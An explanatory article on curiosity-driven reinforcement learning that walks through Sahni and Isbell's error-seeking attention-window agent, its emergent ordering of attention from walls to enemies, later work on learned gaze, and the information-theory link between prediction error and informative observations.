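# How an agent that seeks surprise can order its own learning, from static objects to moving ones

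## Background: prediction error as a reward

In *Hard Attention Control by Mutual Information Maximization*, Sahni and Isbell (2021) trained a simulated agent that saw its surroundings only through a small movable window. They rewarded it for pointing the window where its predictions were wrong. During training, the window settled first on walls, then on the agent itself, then on the goal the agent had to reach, and last on moving enemies. Sahni and Isbell did not program this order, which leaves open where it came from and whether anyone designed it indirectly.

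The experiment belongs to a line of research called artificial curiosity or intrinsic motivation. In this approach, a learning system computes a reward from the state of its own knowledge, so it can be rewarded for exploring even when no task provides a reward. Researchers use it mainly for agents that have to gather their own experience, such as simulated robots and programs that play video games.

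### Agents, rewards and world models

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The program is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. At each step the environment is in some state, such as the position of every piece in a board game. The agent takes an action, the state changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called its policy. Training adjusts the policy to make the total reward over time as large as possible.

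Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the standard scheme, in which a reward shrinks by a constant factor for every step the agent has to wait. With a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies 15 steps away is worth 0.86 now. A policy trained on the sum of these discounted rewards can accept a few poor steps on the way to a good one, whether the rewards come from curiosity or from points in a game.

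Unlike a chess program, which sees the whole board, most agents see only part of their environment. This is called partial observation. Murphy's example is a maze in which the agent sees only what is in front of it. The same view of a door could come from many different places, each of which may require a different action, so the agent cannot choose an action from its current view alone. It has to keep an internal record of what the unseen parts are probably like and correct that record as it observes more.

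Murphy splits the correction into two steps. The agent first predicts its next internal state from its current state and the action it has just taken, then revises that prediction using what it observes. The world model is the part of the agent that predicts what its surroundings are like now or will be next. Surprise is a number, the size of the world model's error on what the agent then observes, and the term does not imply that the agent feels anything.

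A world model can learn without a reward, because each observation shows what the previous prediction should have been. The model is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the prediction error. An agent of this kind has two learners, a world model that reduces its errors and a policy that increases its reward.

### Looking through a window

In Sahni and Isbell's system, the agent sees only a small, movable patch of the scene at each step, called the attention window. A glimpse is one observation made through this window. In one of their two environments, the window revealed 6.25 percent of the image. Placing the window is an action, so a policy can learn where to look just as it could learn where to walk.

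The word "attention" is now more familiar from transformers, the neural networks behind current language models. They use soft attention, which takes in the whole input and weights each part, so even a part with a small weight contributes a little. An attention window is a form of hard attention. The agent never receives anything outside the window, so nothing there contributes to the new observation.

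Because the agent sees through a window, it can measure its prediction error only in the patch it has just looked at, whereas a system that receives the whole scene can check its predictions everywhere at once. The policy therefore has to learn to guess where the error will be large, using only the internal record. Parts of that record go out of date faster than others. A wall that the agent saw ten steps ago is still where it was, but an enemy has probably moved, and the record of its position is only as accurate as the world model's predictions of how enemies move.

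### A reward for being wrong

An agent's reward usually comes from a task, which works badly when the task rarely gives any. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, tested agents on a map from the video game Doom with nine rooms connected by corridors. The agent got a reward of 1 for finding a vest and nothing for anything else, and each attempt lasted at most 2,100 steps. Until an agent trained only on this reward happens to find the vest, every policy it tries gets zero, so training has no signal for improving the policy.

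An intrinsic reward fills the gap. It is a reward the agent computes from its own learning or predictions, not from success at a task. The usual practice is to add it to the task's own reward, which then goes by the name of extrinsic reward. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the general form:

total reward = extrinsic reward + η × intrinsic reward

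The factor η sets the weight of the curiosity reward, and designers can shrink it as training proceeds. Adding a reward changes the problem the agent is solving, so if the curiosity reward never fades, the agent may learn a policy that is not the best one for the task.

Pathak and colleagues trained agents on Super Mario Bros with no extrinsic reward, only curiosity, and the agents still learned to cross a significant portion of the first level. The game may make the method look somewhat better than it is, since an agent has to stay alive and keep moving to see anything new. Even so, the result shows that prediction error alone can produce behavior that looks purposeful.

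The simplest intrinsic reward is surprise itself, and an error-seeking agent is one that receives exactly this. (Some papers call the arrangement adversarial curiosity.) For an agent with an attention window, the calculation runs over the cells or pixels in view:

intrinsic reward = ½ × the sum of (observed value − predicted value)²

Suppose a glimpse covers four cells, two of them wall (value 1) and two empty (value 0), and an untrained world model predicts 0 for all four. The reward is ½ × (1 + 1) = 1. After some training, the model predicts 0.9 for the two wall cells and still 0 for the empty ones, so the reward for the same glimpse falls to ½ × (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.01.

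The policy steers the agent to places where the world model predicts badly. The observations made there become training data, so the predictions for those places improve and the reward there falls. Because training still pushes the policy towards more reward, the policy shifts to places where the predictions are still bad. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, describes this as a game in which the "loss of M is the gain of C", where M is the world model and C is the controller, which is the policy.

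An everyday example shows why the reward falls. Someone moves into a flat and finds three unlabeled switches by the door. The new tenant presses the left switch expecting the kitchen light, but the hall light comes on, so the first press is informative. The second press confirms what the switch does, and by the fifth there is nothing left to learn. The switch still works as it did at first, but the tenant's expectations now match it. A tenant who sought only surprise would move on to the middle switch.

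Robotics researchers still build agents on this loop. In *Learning to See through Action*, Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026) ran it on simulated robot arms watched by a fixed camera. In each cycle, ten copies of the simulation ran for 400 steps each while the agent's models stayed fixed. The 4,000 new experiences were used first to update the policy and then, together with older stored ones, to update the world model and a second network that learns to compress camera images and redraw them. The researchers tested how accurately this second network could redraw 3,000 images from outside the training loop. When the world model's error was the only reward, the redrawing error was about 24 percent lower than with random arm movements. Rewarding the image network's own error instead lowered it by about 21 percent, so the benefit was not specific to the world model's error. Combining the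 two rewards worked better than either alone. Rewarding prediction or redrawing errors seems to yield better training data than moving at random, at least in a simulation this orderly.

### Curiosity and boredom in 1991

Psychologists described curiosity in similar terms long before anyone programmed it. Daniel Berlyne, for example, treated it as a drive triggered by novelty, surprise, complexity and incongruity (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026, *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*).

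Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist then at the Technical University of Munich, first worked out the computational version in 1990. *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991) proposed rewarding a controller whenever its world model's predictions failed to match reality. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) explained how this leads to boredom. As the model adapts, its predictions often improve, so the controller gets less reward for provoking the same situation again and turns to parts of the environment that it cannot yet predict. "Boredom" describes how a reward-maximizing controller behaves once a source of reward runs out, and nothing in the program represents it.

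The second of these papers also changed the reward. Instead of the size of the error, it rewarded learning progress, the improvement in the model's predictions, because an agent rewarded for raw error can get stuck on something random from which it learns nothing. Schmidhuber tested the new reward in a two-dimensional world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly predictable. The model's error on the predictable part fell up to ten times faster than with random search, because the agent soon concentrated on the states where its model could still improve. The world was small even by the standards of the early 1990s, and "up to" leaves the typical gain unclear, but the experiment showed that an agent could learn much faster by choosing its own training examples.

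Both rewards are still in use. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) calls raw prediction error Curiosity V1 and improvement in prediction Curiosity V2. Sahni and Isbell used the older kind, raw error, as the reward for moving the attention window.

In both versions, the world model learns from what the agent does, and the state of that learning determines what the agent does next. Amayuelas and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, want to reserve the word "curiosity" for systems with this two-way connection. An agent that acts at random may see and learn from many things, but its learning does not affect where it goes, so by their standard it is exploring without being curious. This standard is useful here because a change in what the agent has learned can show up as a change in what it looks at only when learning steers behavior.

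### What "curriculum" can mean

Sahni and Isbell call the sequence from walls to enemies a curriculum. In general, a curriculum is an order in which a learner meets or concentrates on different material. This definition is loose enough to cover three different things. In a school, it could mean the order set by the syllabus, which puts fractions before algebra. It could also mean the order in which a pupil chooses to revise at home, where they may spend the whole evening on algebra. Or it could mean the order in which the pupil actually becomes able to do things, which a teacher can find out only by testing.

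The *order presented* corresponds to the syllabus, in which someone other than the learner arranges the material, usually from easy to hard. Zarifis and colleagues did this when they started their robot arms in an empty scene and added objects later. They reasoned that an agent that already knows how its own arm moves will make few errors predicting that movement, so the remaining surprise will come mostly from contact with objects.

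The *order chosen* is the sequence in which the agent's own policy selects data. In the same experiment, the designers decided when objects appeared, but within each stage the policy chose every arm movement and therefore every image the networks trained on.

The *order learned* is the sequence in which skills appear or errors fall. *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) describes this order in an infant who builds more and more complex behaviors on top of simpler ones. The description fits both an infant whose parent hands over toys in a careful sequence and one who picks them out of a heap.

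Any one of these orders can exist without the others. A learner that receives its examples in shuffled order may still master some kinds well before others. An agent that chooses its own data can point its window at a flickering screen for hours and learn nothing from it. A designer can present the easy cases first to a learner that then fails at all of them.

Sahni and Isbell trained their agent on recorded episodes in which walls, goal and enemies shared the scene from the start, so no syllabus put one kind of object before another. The agent's policy decided which patch of each scene to look at. For each kind of object, they plotted two quantities over training: the share of frames in which the chosen patch was on it, and the world model's remaining error in reconstructing it. Their sequence of walls, self, goal and enemies summarizes the first plot, so it describes the order in which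 the agent chose to look at things. The order in which it learned them has to be read from the second plot.

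## The experiment in which attention moved from walls to enemies

Sahni and Isbell built their system from three parts that learn. The memory, which is the world model, records the scene and predicts how it will change. The glimpse agent is a policy that places the attention window. The environment agent is a second policy, with its own separate reward, that moves the agent around and tries to reach the goal. Sahni and Isbell trained the memory and the glimpse agent on recordings before the environment agent began to learn. Attention moved from walls to enemies during this first phase, so success at the task did not affect that order.

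They call the memory the Dynamic Memory Map. Sahni, Isbell and Shray Bansal presented an earlier version at a workshop in 2020, where they described the attention controller as "adversarially trained".

### One time step

The map, written μ, is a grid of numbers laid out like the scene, so whatever the agent has recorded about the top left corner sits in the top left of the grid. It starts each episode empty. Every time step then runs through the same five operations:

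1. A network R converts the map into a picture of the whole scene, τ = R(μ). The picture includes everything outside the window, so most of it is a guess.
2. The glimpse agent reads the map and chooses a location for the window, which then reveals the observation o.
3. The write module stores the observation: μʷ = C × B(W(o), μ) + (1 − C) × μ. Here W encodes the observation, B blends it with what the map already held, and C is a mask that equals 1 under the window and 0 everywhere else.
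4. The environment agent reads the updated map μʷ and chooses a move, a.
5. The step module S predicts how the scene will change and produces the map for the next time step: next μ = μ + S(μʷ, a).

The mask limits writing to the part of the map the agent has just seen, but the step module can change the whole map. Suppose one glimpse shows an enemy in the second column of a grid and the next shows it in the third. A well-trained step module moves the recorded enemy to the fourth column and then the fifth, even while the agent is looking at the other side of the scene. The agent gets only one glimpse before it has to act, so it cannot complete its record by scanning a frozen scene.

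The step module's design goes back to SpatialNet, a video-prediction network. Du and Narasimhan (2019), in *Task-Agnostic Dynamics Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built it to store information about each object at that object's place in a grid. They ran it for 20 steps on its own predictions and counted the objects that disappeared from the picture. SpatialNet lost an average of 0.13 objects per video, while an older network that compressed each frame into a single list of numbers lost 1.0. In one example, the older network also lost an interior wall that SpatialNet kept.

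SpatialNet does not take the agent's actions as input, because Du and Narasimhan wanted to train it on videos unrelated to a task. Sahni and Isbell added the agent's actions as an input, but not the enemies'. The memory can therefore track the agent from a known starting point and its moves since then, but it has to infer an enemy's direction of travel from observations at different times.

### One error, two learners

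The memory learns by reducing two losses, or measures of error. Both apply only under the window:

write loss = C × ‖τʷ − o‖

step loss = next C × ‖next τ − next o‖

The write loss compares a glimpse with the picture the memory draws immediately after storing it (τʷ), so it is large when the memory inaccurately reproduces what the agent has just seen. The step loss compares the next glimpse with the picture the memory drew before that glimpse arrived, so it is large when something moved in a way the step module did not predict. Two small penalties, each weighted 0.01, discourage large numbers in the map and in the step module's output.

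Sahni and Isbell add up the losses over a whole sequence of time steps and adjust the networks to reduce the total, so a late error can correct earlier predictions. If the window covers an enemy at step 3 and next covers it at step 9, somewhere other than predicted, the error at step 9 changes how the memory updates its record of the enemy during the steps between.

The glimpse agent's reward is surprise, measured on the same prediction as the step loss, so it learns to increase the quantity that the other learner is trained to reduce. It also gets a small bonus, with a weight of 0.001, for varying its choices. Sahni and Isbell derive the surprise reward from mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

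### Two small worlds

The first environment is a gridworld, a board of squares with walls, a goal, enemies and the agent. The agent can move in four directions. Enemies travel in a straight line until they hit something and then bounce back. The system receives the board as layers of zeros and ones, with a separate layer for each kind of object. When the memory fails to predict a square, the error therefore adds the same amount to the glimpse agent's reward whether the square holds a wall or an enemy.

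Sahni and Isbell took the second environment, PhysEnv, from Du and Narasimhan, who had designed it as a set of games with simple physics. Around ten boxes and circles move about among up to three interior walls, and their speeds and rotations differ from one episode to the next. The system receives color images of 84 by 84 pixels, and the window reveals 21 by 21 of them. (The map also measures 21 by 21, but each of its cells stands for a block of four by four pixels.)

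For both worlds, the training data were recordings of full frames and the agent's moves, without rewards. The program passed on only the part of each frame under the window. The PhysEnv recordings ran to 500,000 steps and came from an agent that had already learned the task, because an agent moving at random died too quickly to produce useful episodes. Since the scenes were already recorded, the glimpse agent's choice of where to place the window affected only which parts of them the memory learned from.

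### The timeline in the gridworld

Sahni and Isbell plotted glimpses and errors for each kind of object. They also replayed one gridworld test episode at several points in training and drew heat maps of where the glimpse agent was likely to look.

After about 100 training iterations, the heat map covered most of the board. The memory's picture did not yet match anything in the scene, so almost every location gave a high reward and training favored none of them.

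By iteration 2,000, the window was finding walls and staying on them. Sahni and Isbell attribute this to the length of the walls, which fill many neighboring squares and so produce a large, dependable error. The error for walls then fell quickly.

Around iteration 10,000, the window switched to the agent. At the peak, over 70 percent of glimpses contained the agent, and the heat map for iteration 11,000 shows the policy concentrating on it alone. Sahni and Isbell call the agent's movements apparently erratic, which would fit recordings of random moves. But the step module receives each move as an input, so the movements became predictable once the memory had learned what each action does.

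While the window stayed on the agent, the errors for walls and for the goal rose again. Sahni and Isbell describe this as forgetting. Neural networks often forget part of what they have learned when their training data change, and here the glimpse agent caused the change.

By iteration 19,000, the memory could track the agent with almost no observations of it. In the replayed episode, the window reached the agent at step 8 and rarely went back, yet the picture kept showing the agent in the right square. The window had meanwhile returned briefly to goals and walls. A little before iteration 20,000, the memory could represent walls, goal and agent together, but it still could not track enemies. By iteration 21,000, the window had moved on to enemies. It reached one at step 14 of the replayed episode, and from then on the policy put all its probability near that enemy.

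Sahni and Isbell summarize this as a gradual move from static to dynamic objects. That fits the start and end of the sequence better than the middle, because the agent moves but came second, while the goal stands still but came third. The goal is also the hardest to count as a separate stage, since in the detailed account it shares a short period with the walls, when the memory had partly lost both. A more cautious order would be walls, the agent, a short return to the walls and goal, and then enemies. The sequence took roughly the first 20,000 iterations, and the error curves had leveled off by iteration 200,000.

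Sahni and Isbell do not report how many training runs or random seeds (the starting values of a run) the timeline is based on, and it may well describe a single run. With a different seed, the switches could come earlier or later, and the brief return to the goal might not appear. The share of glimpses containing an object is also an imprecise measure of why the window was placed there, since one glimpse can include both an enemy and part of a wall. The heat maps are more direct evidence because they show the policy's preferences, but they come from one episode.

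They published no such breakdown by object for PhysEnv. Their project page, *hard attention control*, describes the order in which the fully trained agent looks around a PhysEnv episode, but that order covers a few seconds of play, not stages of training. The window goes first to the goal. It skips the agent, whose position the memory predicts correctly without a glimpse, and moves to the enemies, which start in random places. By the time the agent reaches the first goal, the window has found and tracked four enemies. The memory then predicts a new goal slightly below the old one. The window moves there, but the spot is empty. The prediction then jumps to the far left, where the next glimpse shows the goal.

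The project page gives the same reason for looking at the first goal as for not looking at the agent, which is that each starts in the same place in every episode. A fixed starting place cannot explain the difference on its own. A glimpse of the agent may be worth so little because its later movements are easy to predict from its actions.

### How accurate the pictures were

Sahni and Isbell compared their glimpse agent with three other ways of placing the window. In the random baseline, the window moved to a random location at each step. In the follow baseline, it stayed on the agent, an arrangement they took from Parisotto and Salakhutdinov's *Neural Map* (2017). In the third, they trained the glimpse agent on the task's own reward, as Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues had done in 2014. The test used runs of 25 consecutive observations from six new episodes and measured the average error per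 pixel over the whole scene, including the parts outside the window.

| Placement of the window | Error in the gridworld | Error in PhysEnv |
|---|---|---|
| Error-seeking | 0.00555 | 0.0521 |
| Random | 0.00767 | 0.0614 |
| Trained on task reward | 0.00827 | 0.0826 |
| Following the agent | 0.0194 | 0.1186 |

The error-seeking agent did best in both worlds, with about 28 percent less error than random looking in the gridworld and 15 percent less in PhysEnv. Random looking left streaks and blurs in the pictures where the window had last caught a moving object. Training on the task reward worked worse than random looking in both worlds. Sahni and Isbell suspect the task reward is too unclear a signal for learning where to look, and the policy trained on it did spread its glimpses much more widely than the error-seeking one.

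They also measured how much error each policy found under its window during testing. This error shrank over training as the memory improved, but the error-seeking agent kept finding the most, evidently because it had learned to anticipate where the picture would be wrong.

Sahni and Isbell conjecture that the curriculum explains the better pictures. Their comparison cannot settle this, because the error-seeking agent differed from the random baseline both in the training examples it gave the memory and in the glimpses it chose during the test. A window that keeps returning to moving enemies would produce a more accurate picture even if the memory behind it had learned no more than the others. Training a memory with one policy and testing it with another could separate the two effects, but they report no such experiment.

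### Using the picture to reach a goal

In the second phase, Sahni and Isbell froze the memory and the glimpse agent and trained the environment agent with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In PhysEnv, the error-seeking system earned more reward than the follow and task-reward baselines, but less than an agent that could see the whole screen. The follow baseline did not learn the task at all, probably because its window rarely showed the goal or the enemies. Sahni and Isbell do not discuss how random looking performed here, although it had come closest in the test of picture accuracy.

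In the gridworld, every baseline did about as well at the task as the error-seeking system, despite producing worse pictures. Sahni and Isbell attribute this to the small board and simple enemies, which make an accurate picture unnecessary. Neither environment therefore shows both results. The object-by-object timeline comes from the gridworld, and the task advantage comes from PhysEnv.

Sahni and Isbell also trained all three parts together in PhysEnv, starting from random values and without prior recordings. This system did only slightly worse than the one trained in two phases, which makes the method look more practical. Training this way is hard because the environment agent has to act on a map whose meaning keeps changing while the memory trains. They left for future work the problem that an error-seeking window can get stuck on random events.

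### Learned gaze since 2021

No one appears to have published a replication. Researchers have continued to train systems to choose where they look, but most have replaced the error-seeking reward with something else.

In *Integrating Motion into Vision Models for Better Visual Prediction*, Hazoglou and Hylton (2019) had already given a movable camera a reflex that turned it towards areas of high prediction error. They built this reflex in, whereas Sahni and Isbell's glimpse agent had to learn where errors would occur.

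In *Learning to Look by Self-Prediction* (Grimes, Modayil and colleagues, 2023), a network predicted a robot sensor's future readings from camera images. The agent controlling the camera was rewarded for lower prediction error, not higher, and it learned to keep the chosen sensor at a consistent spot in the camera's view. Low error is a sensible target when the designer has already chosen what to predict, but an agent that had to predict whatever was under its own window could earn the same reward by staring at a blank wall.

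*Active Vision Reinforcement Learning under Limited Visual Observability* (Shang and Ryoo, 2023) reports the largest test of a movable window in simulated games. The agents played 26 Atari games, with five random seeds each, and placed the window in one of 16 positions at every step. A separate network used two successive glimpses to predict which action the agent had taken between them. Wrong predictions lowered the agent's reward, so training favored views that showed the effects of its own actions.

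With a window covering about a third of the screen, these agents scored 0.805, on a scale where 1 is the score of a standard agent that sees everything. Agents whose window was placed at random scored 0.367, and agents trained without the penalty scored 0.421. Agents therefore learned poorly where to look from the game's reward alone, much as Sahni and Isbell had found in PhysEnv. With the penalty alone, the gaze policy usually failed to learn. Sahni and Isbell's glimpse agent, by contrast, learned using only an intrinsic reward.

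Shang and Ryoo also examined where the trained agents looked. In some games the window stayed on a fixed region, such as the place where enemies appear, and in Boxing and Freeway it followed a moving figure, though imperfectly. An agent can evidently learn to track moving objects without any reward for surprise. Because their analysis covers finished policies, it does not show whether such an agent would first attend to walls and its own body.

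Other systems explore still images. The model in *Active Sensing with Predictive Coding and Uncertainty Minimization* (2023) explores a hidden picture through a series of fixations without any task signal. Even when the researchers had it classify the picture, the classification error trained only a separate decision network and did not affect where the model looked. *AdaGlimpse* (2024) describes a system that reconstructs photographs from a few glimpses and learns both where to look and how far to zoom in. A still image doesn't change, so what the system has seen stays current, and nothing corresponds to the last stage in the gridworld, when the window had to keep returning to enemies.

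Looking at an object again becomes useful once objects move. *A Robotics-Inspired Scanpath Model Reveals the Importance of Uncertainty* (2024) describes a simulation of human gaze in moving scenes. When uncertainty about the objects influenced where the simulated gaze went next, it returned more often to objects it had already visited. It also reproduced a delay that people typically show before such returns, which other models add as a separate rule.

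In robotics, the reward usually comes from the task. The system in *Eye, Robot* (2025) learns to look wherever helps a robot arm match demonstrated movements, while the arm's policy is still being learned. This reward may teach gaze better than that of Sahni and Isbell's baseline, because every arm movement can provide feedback, while an agent reaches a goal only occasionally. *Look, Focus, Act* (2025) avoids having to choose a reward by using a headset to record where human operators look and training the robot to imitate them.

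*LEAP* (2026) shows how much a task-based gaze depends on whether the task requires looking around. A four-legged robot with a movable camera had to navigate using maps that it built from its own observations. It learned to look mostly ahead and down, and used most of its camera movement to survey the goal and the terrain. The researchers then gave another version accurate maps from the simulator but left its camera control unchanged. In that version, the camera drifted into a corner of its range, since looking around no longer improved the robot's performance. An error-seeking reward does not depend on the task in this way, because it rewards wrong predictions whether or not the task requires right ones. In the gridworld, for example, the window learned to follow enemies that the environment agent could apparently handle without an accurate picture.

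Learned gaze has also become a way to study human vision. *Why We Look Where We Look* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train where a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, looks in order to understand a scene. *FoAViS* (2026) describes a system that learns a visual task and a gaze policy together. Its gaze found more informative regions than random or rule-based looking did, and it reproduced some statistics of human eye movements, including a tendency not to return immediately to a place just viewed. Training the two parts together was difficult, and the researchers have no general solution.

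The agent has to choose good glimpses and also combine them into one picture. *MNIST-PRO* (2026) tests how well current AI models do this with handwritten digits, which they recognize easily when they see the whole image. When the same models had to explore a digit through small glimpses, they often failed to assemble the pieces. Sahni and Isbell's memory has an advantage here because it is designed to write each glimpse into the matching place on a map. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), a review of agents that keep learning over long periods, argues that methods for choosing observations already exist. Most of the agents it covers still learn from whatever view their designers gave them.

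## Why looking at the largest error can gather information

Sahni and Isbell's stated aim was to choose the window location that shares the most information with the scene at the next time step. They simplified that aim to reach the squared-error reward, which favors surprise. The simplifications matter because a surprising glimpse may not be informative. It can contradict every prediction and still leave the agent no better at predicting the same spot a moment later.

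### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. If a quantity X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a toss of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits. The conditional entropy H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, after someone learns Y. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty:

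I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Suppose a marble is equally likely to be in any of four boxes, so the uncertainty about its position is 2 bits. If the first box opened contains the marble, which happens a quarter of the time, no uncertainty remains. Otherwise the marble is in one of the other three boxes, and the uncertainty is 1.58 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 1.19 bits, so opening a box provides 0.81 bits of information about the marble's position. The second form of the equation gives the same answer, because the result of opening the box has an entropy of 0.81 bits, and anyone who already knew the marble's position could predict that result with certainty.

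### From the aim to the reward

Write s for the scene, τ for the memory's picture of it and l for the location of the window. The derivation then has five steps:

1. The aim is to choose l so as to maximize I(next s; l) = H(next s) − H(next s | l). This is the uncertainty about the next scene minus the uncertainty that remains after the look.
2. Sahni and Isbell drop the first term. The second, −H(next s | l), equals the average of log p(next s | l), so the agent should look wherever this makes the next scene most probable under its own beliefs.
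3. They assume that the agent's belief about the next scene is a Gaussian (a bell curve) centered on the memory's next picture, with a variance of 1 everywhere. The log-probability is then a constant minus ½ Σ (next s − next τ)², so the agent should make the squared error of the next picture small.
4. They argue that the way to do this is to look where the present picture is most wrong, because the memory will then have recent information about that region. The quantity to maximize becomes ½ Σ (s − τ)², summed over the window.
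5. They add the small bonus for varied looking, which is the entropy H(l) of the glimpse policy. This term comes from the other form of mutual information, H(l) − H(l | next s).

Step 4 changes the objective from a small error in the next picture to a large error in the present one. Sahni and Isbell point out that the final objective is not the mutual information they started with. Some of the gaps between the two are harmless, but others determine what the agent looks at.

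Dropping H(next s) does little harm. To compute it, the agent would have to average over every place the window could have gone, but it gets only one glimpse of each scene. The uncertainty before a look is the same whichever location the agent chooses, so the term doesn't affect any single choice. The argument is less exact over a whole episode, because earlier glimpses affect how much uncertainty remains before later ones.

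H(l) − H(next s | l) combines terms from two expansions of the mutual information, and it equals the mutual information plus H(l) minus H(next s). The policy has no influence over H(next s), because the window cannot change what happens in a recorded scene. The mixture therefore amounts to mutual information with an extra preference for varied looking, which the small weight keeps weak.

The stated aim is slightly odd. Where the window points has no effect on the walls or enemies, so the agent learns nothing about the next scene from the location alone, only from what it sees there. Sahni and Isbell explain their formula as the reduction in uncertainty "after an observation is made", which fits the information in the glimpse better than the information in its location. The rest of the derivation makes sense if the formula is read that way.

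The fixed variance in step 3 is a bigger problem. A Gaussian with standard deviation σ has entropy log(σ√(2πe)), which depends only on its spread. *Hierarchical-Hyperplane Kernels for Actively Learning Gaussian Process Models of Nonstationary Systems* (2023) uses this expression for measurement noise. If the agent's belief really had a variance of 1 after every look, its entropy would never change and no look would be better than another. The squared error instead measures how far the picture is from the actual scene. The fixed variance also treats every part of the scene as equally noisy, so a miss of 0.5 counts the same whether it comes from a wall the agent has not yet seen or from a screen that flickers at random.

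Step 4 assumes that seeing a region now makes it predictable at the next step. This is true of a wall, partly true of an enemy, and entirely false of something random. Suppose an enemy moves one square per step along a corridor and the agent has glimpsed it once. The memory has the enemy's position but not its direction, so the best forecast is 0.5 for the square on either side, with an expected squared error of 0.25 for each. A second glimpse shows which way it is moving.

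Step 4 also leaves out what a glimpse reveals about places outside the window. Seeing one end of a wall may indicate where the rest of it runs, which would improve the picture well beyond the patch in view, but the reward counts only the error under the window.

### A version closer to the theory

Sahni and Isbell also tried a method that uses only one expansion, H(l) − H(l | s), and approximates both of its terms. They trained an additional network, q, to predict where the window had just been. Its inputs were the memory's map before and after the glimpse and the agent's last action. The glimpse agent's reward was log q(l), the log-probability that this network gave to the true location. Because no prediction can score higher on average than the true probabilities, the average reward plus H(l) cannot exceed the mutual information. The method is a variational approximation because it raises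 this lower bound.

The reward is indirectly tied to surprise. If a glimpse reveals an enemy where the map had none, the map changes sharply at that spot, so the location is easy to guess and the reward is high. If the glimpse shows a wall that the memory had already predicted, the map barely changes, so the location is hard to guess and the reward is low.

The variational method did worse in the gridworld. With both methods, the memory learned to reproduce the current glimpse almost perfectly, but the variational method's error over the whole scene stayed high because its memory did not retain earlier glimpses or learn to predict how unseen parts would change.

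Sahni and Isbell suggest that the rewards were too noisy. In theory, q should predict the location from the true state of the scene, but it had only the map, which was still being learned. A poor map can produce poor rewards, which lead the agent to choose poor training data for the map. They also note that the agent can earn a high reward by always moving the window to the same place, since q can then predict the location every time. The true mutual information would be zero in this case, because H(l) would be zero, but an agent can still learn to do this if the weight on varying where it looks is too low.

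They say the method might need extensive tuning. We can therefore conclude little from its failure about mutual information as an aim, since the method is only one way of estimating it. The squared error has a practical advantage because the agent can compute it directly from each glimpse, without first training a second network.

### Two cells with the same error

A scene with two cells is enough to distinguish error from information. The window covers one cell at a time. One cell holds a 0 or a 1, with equal probability, and keeps that value for the whole episode. The other shows the result of a new fair coin toss at every step.

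Before the first glimpse, the best forecast for either cell is 0.5. Whichever value the cell has, the forecast is off by 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25. The agent's reward is half of that, 0.125.

| | Looking at the fixed cell | Looking at the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the glimpse | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Information about the next scene | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Expected squared error of the next picture, both cells | 0.25 | 0.5 |

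At the first step, both glimpses bring the same reward although only one is useful, and at the second step the useless one brings more. An agent that has seen the fixed cell can predict it exactly and gets no reward for looking again, while each glimpse of the coin still gives a reward of 0.125 and always will. This is the simplest form of noise fixation, in which an agent keeps looking at something unpredictable and learns nothing from it.

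The general rule behind the example splits the expected error into two parts:

expected squared error = (best possible forecast − actual forecast)² + irreducible noise

The best possible forecast is the average outcome given everything the agent could have learned. The first term is the learnable part of the prediction error, and irreducible noise is the part that learning cannot remove. For the fixed cell, the best forecast is the cell's true value, so the whole 0.25 is learnable. For the coin, the best forecast is 0.5, which the agent already predicts, so the whole 0.25 is noise. If an untrained memory predicted 0.9 for the coin, the expected error would be 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41, and training could remove only the 0.16.

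An agent that sees a single error of 0.25 cannot tell how much of it comes from each part. The split also depends on what the agent can observe. Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020) point out in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* that a limited view acts like additional noise, because what the agent has to predict may depend on something outside its view.

### When the most uncertain observation is the most informative

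Statisticians faced the same choice when they had to decide which experiment to run. In 1956 Dennis Lindley proposed choosing the experiment that would, on average, most reduce the uncertainty about whatever the experimenter wants to know. As the survey *Optimal experimental design* (2024) shows, this reduction is the mutual information between the unknown and the observation, and one way to write it is

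information gained = H(observation) − H(observation | the unknown)

The first term measures how hard the result is to predict now. The second measures how hard it would be to predict even for someone who knew the truth, which is the noise. The difference is 1 − 0 = 1 bit for the fixed cell and 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the coin.

If the noise has the same entropy wherever one could measure, the second term cannot affect the choice, so the most informative measurement is the one whose result is most uncertain. Loredo's *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* describes this as learning most "by sampling where we know the least". Choosing measurements this way is called maximum entropy sampling, which Shewry and Wynn introduced in 1987 for deciding which sites to sample.

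Sebastiani and Wynn (2000) showed in *Maximum entropy sampling and optimal Bayesian experimental design* that the rule holds for a broad class of models, including nonlinear ones. Their argument starts from the joint entropy of the unknown and the observation, which equals the entropy of the observation plus the uncertainty about the unknown that remains after it. If this sum is the same for every possible experiment, an experiment with a less predictable result must leave less uncertainty about the unknown.

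Loredo tested the rule on a simulated star whose planet makes it wobble. Ten equally noisy velocity measurements had left the orbit uncertain. Loredo took the next measurement at the time when the predicted velocities were most uncertain. That measurement cut the uncertainty about the length of the orbit by more than half, and the combined uncertainty about the orbit's three unknown properties by a factor of 5.8. The next two reduced the combined uncertainty by further factors of 3.9 and 1.8.

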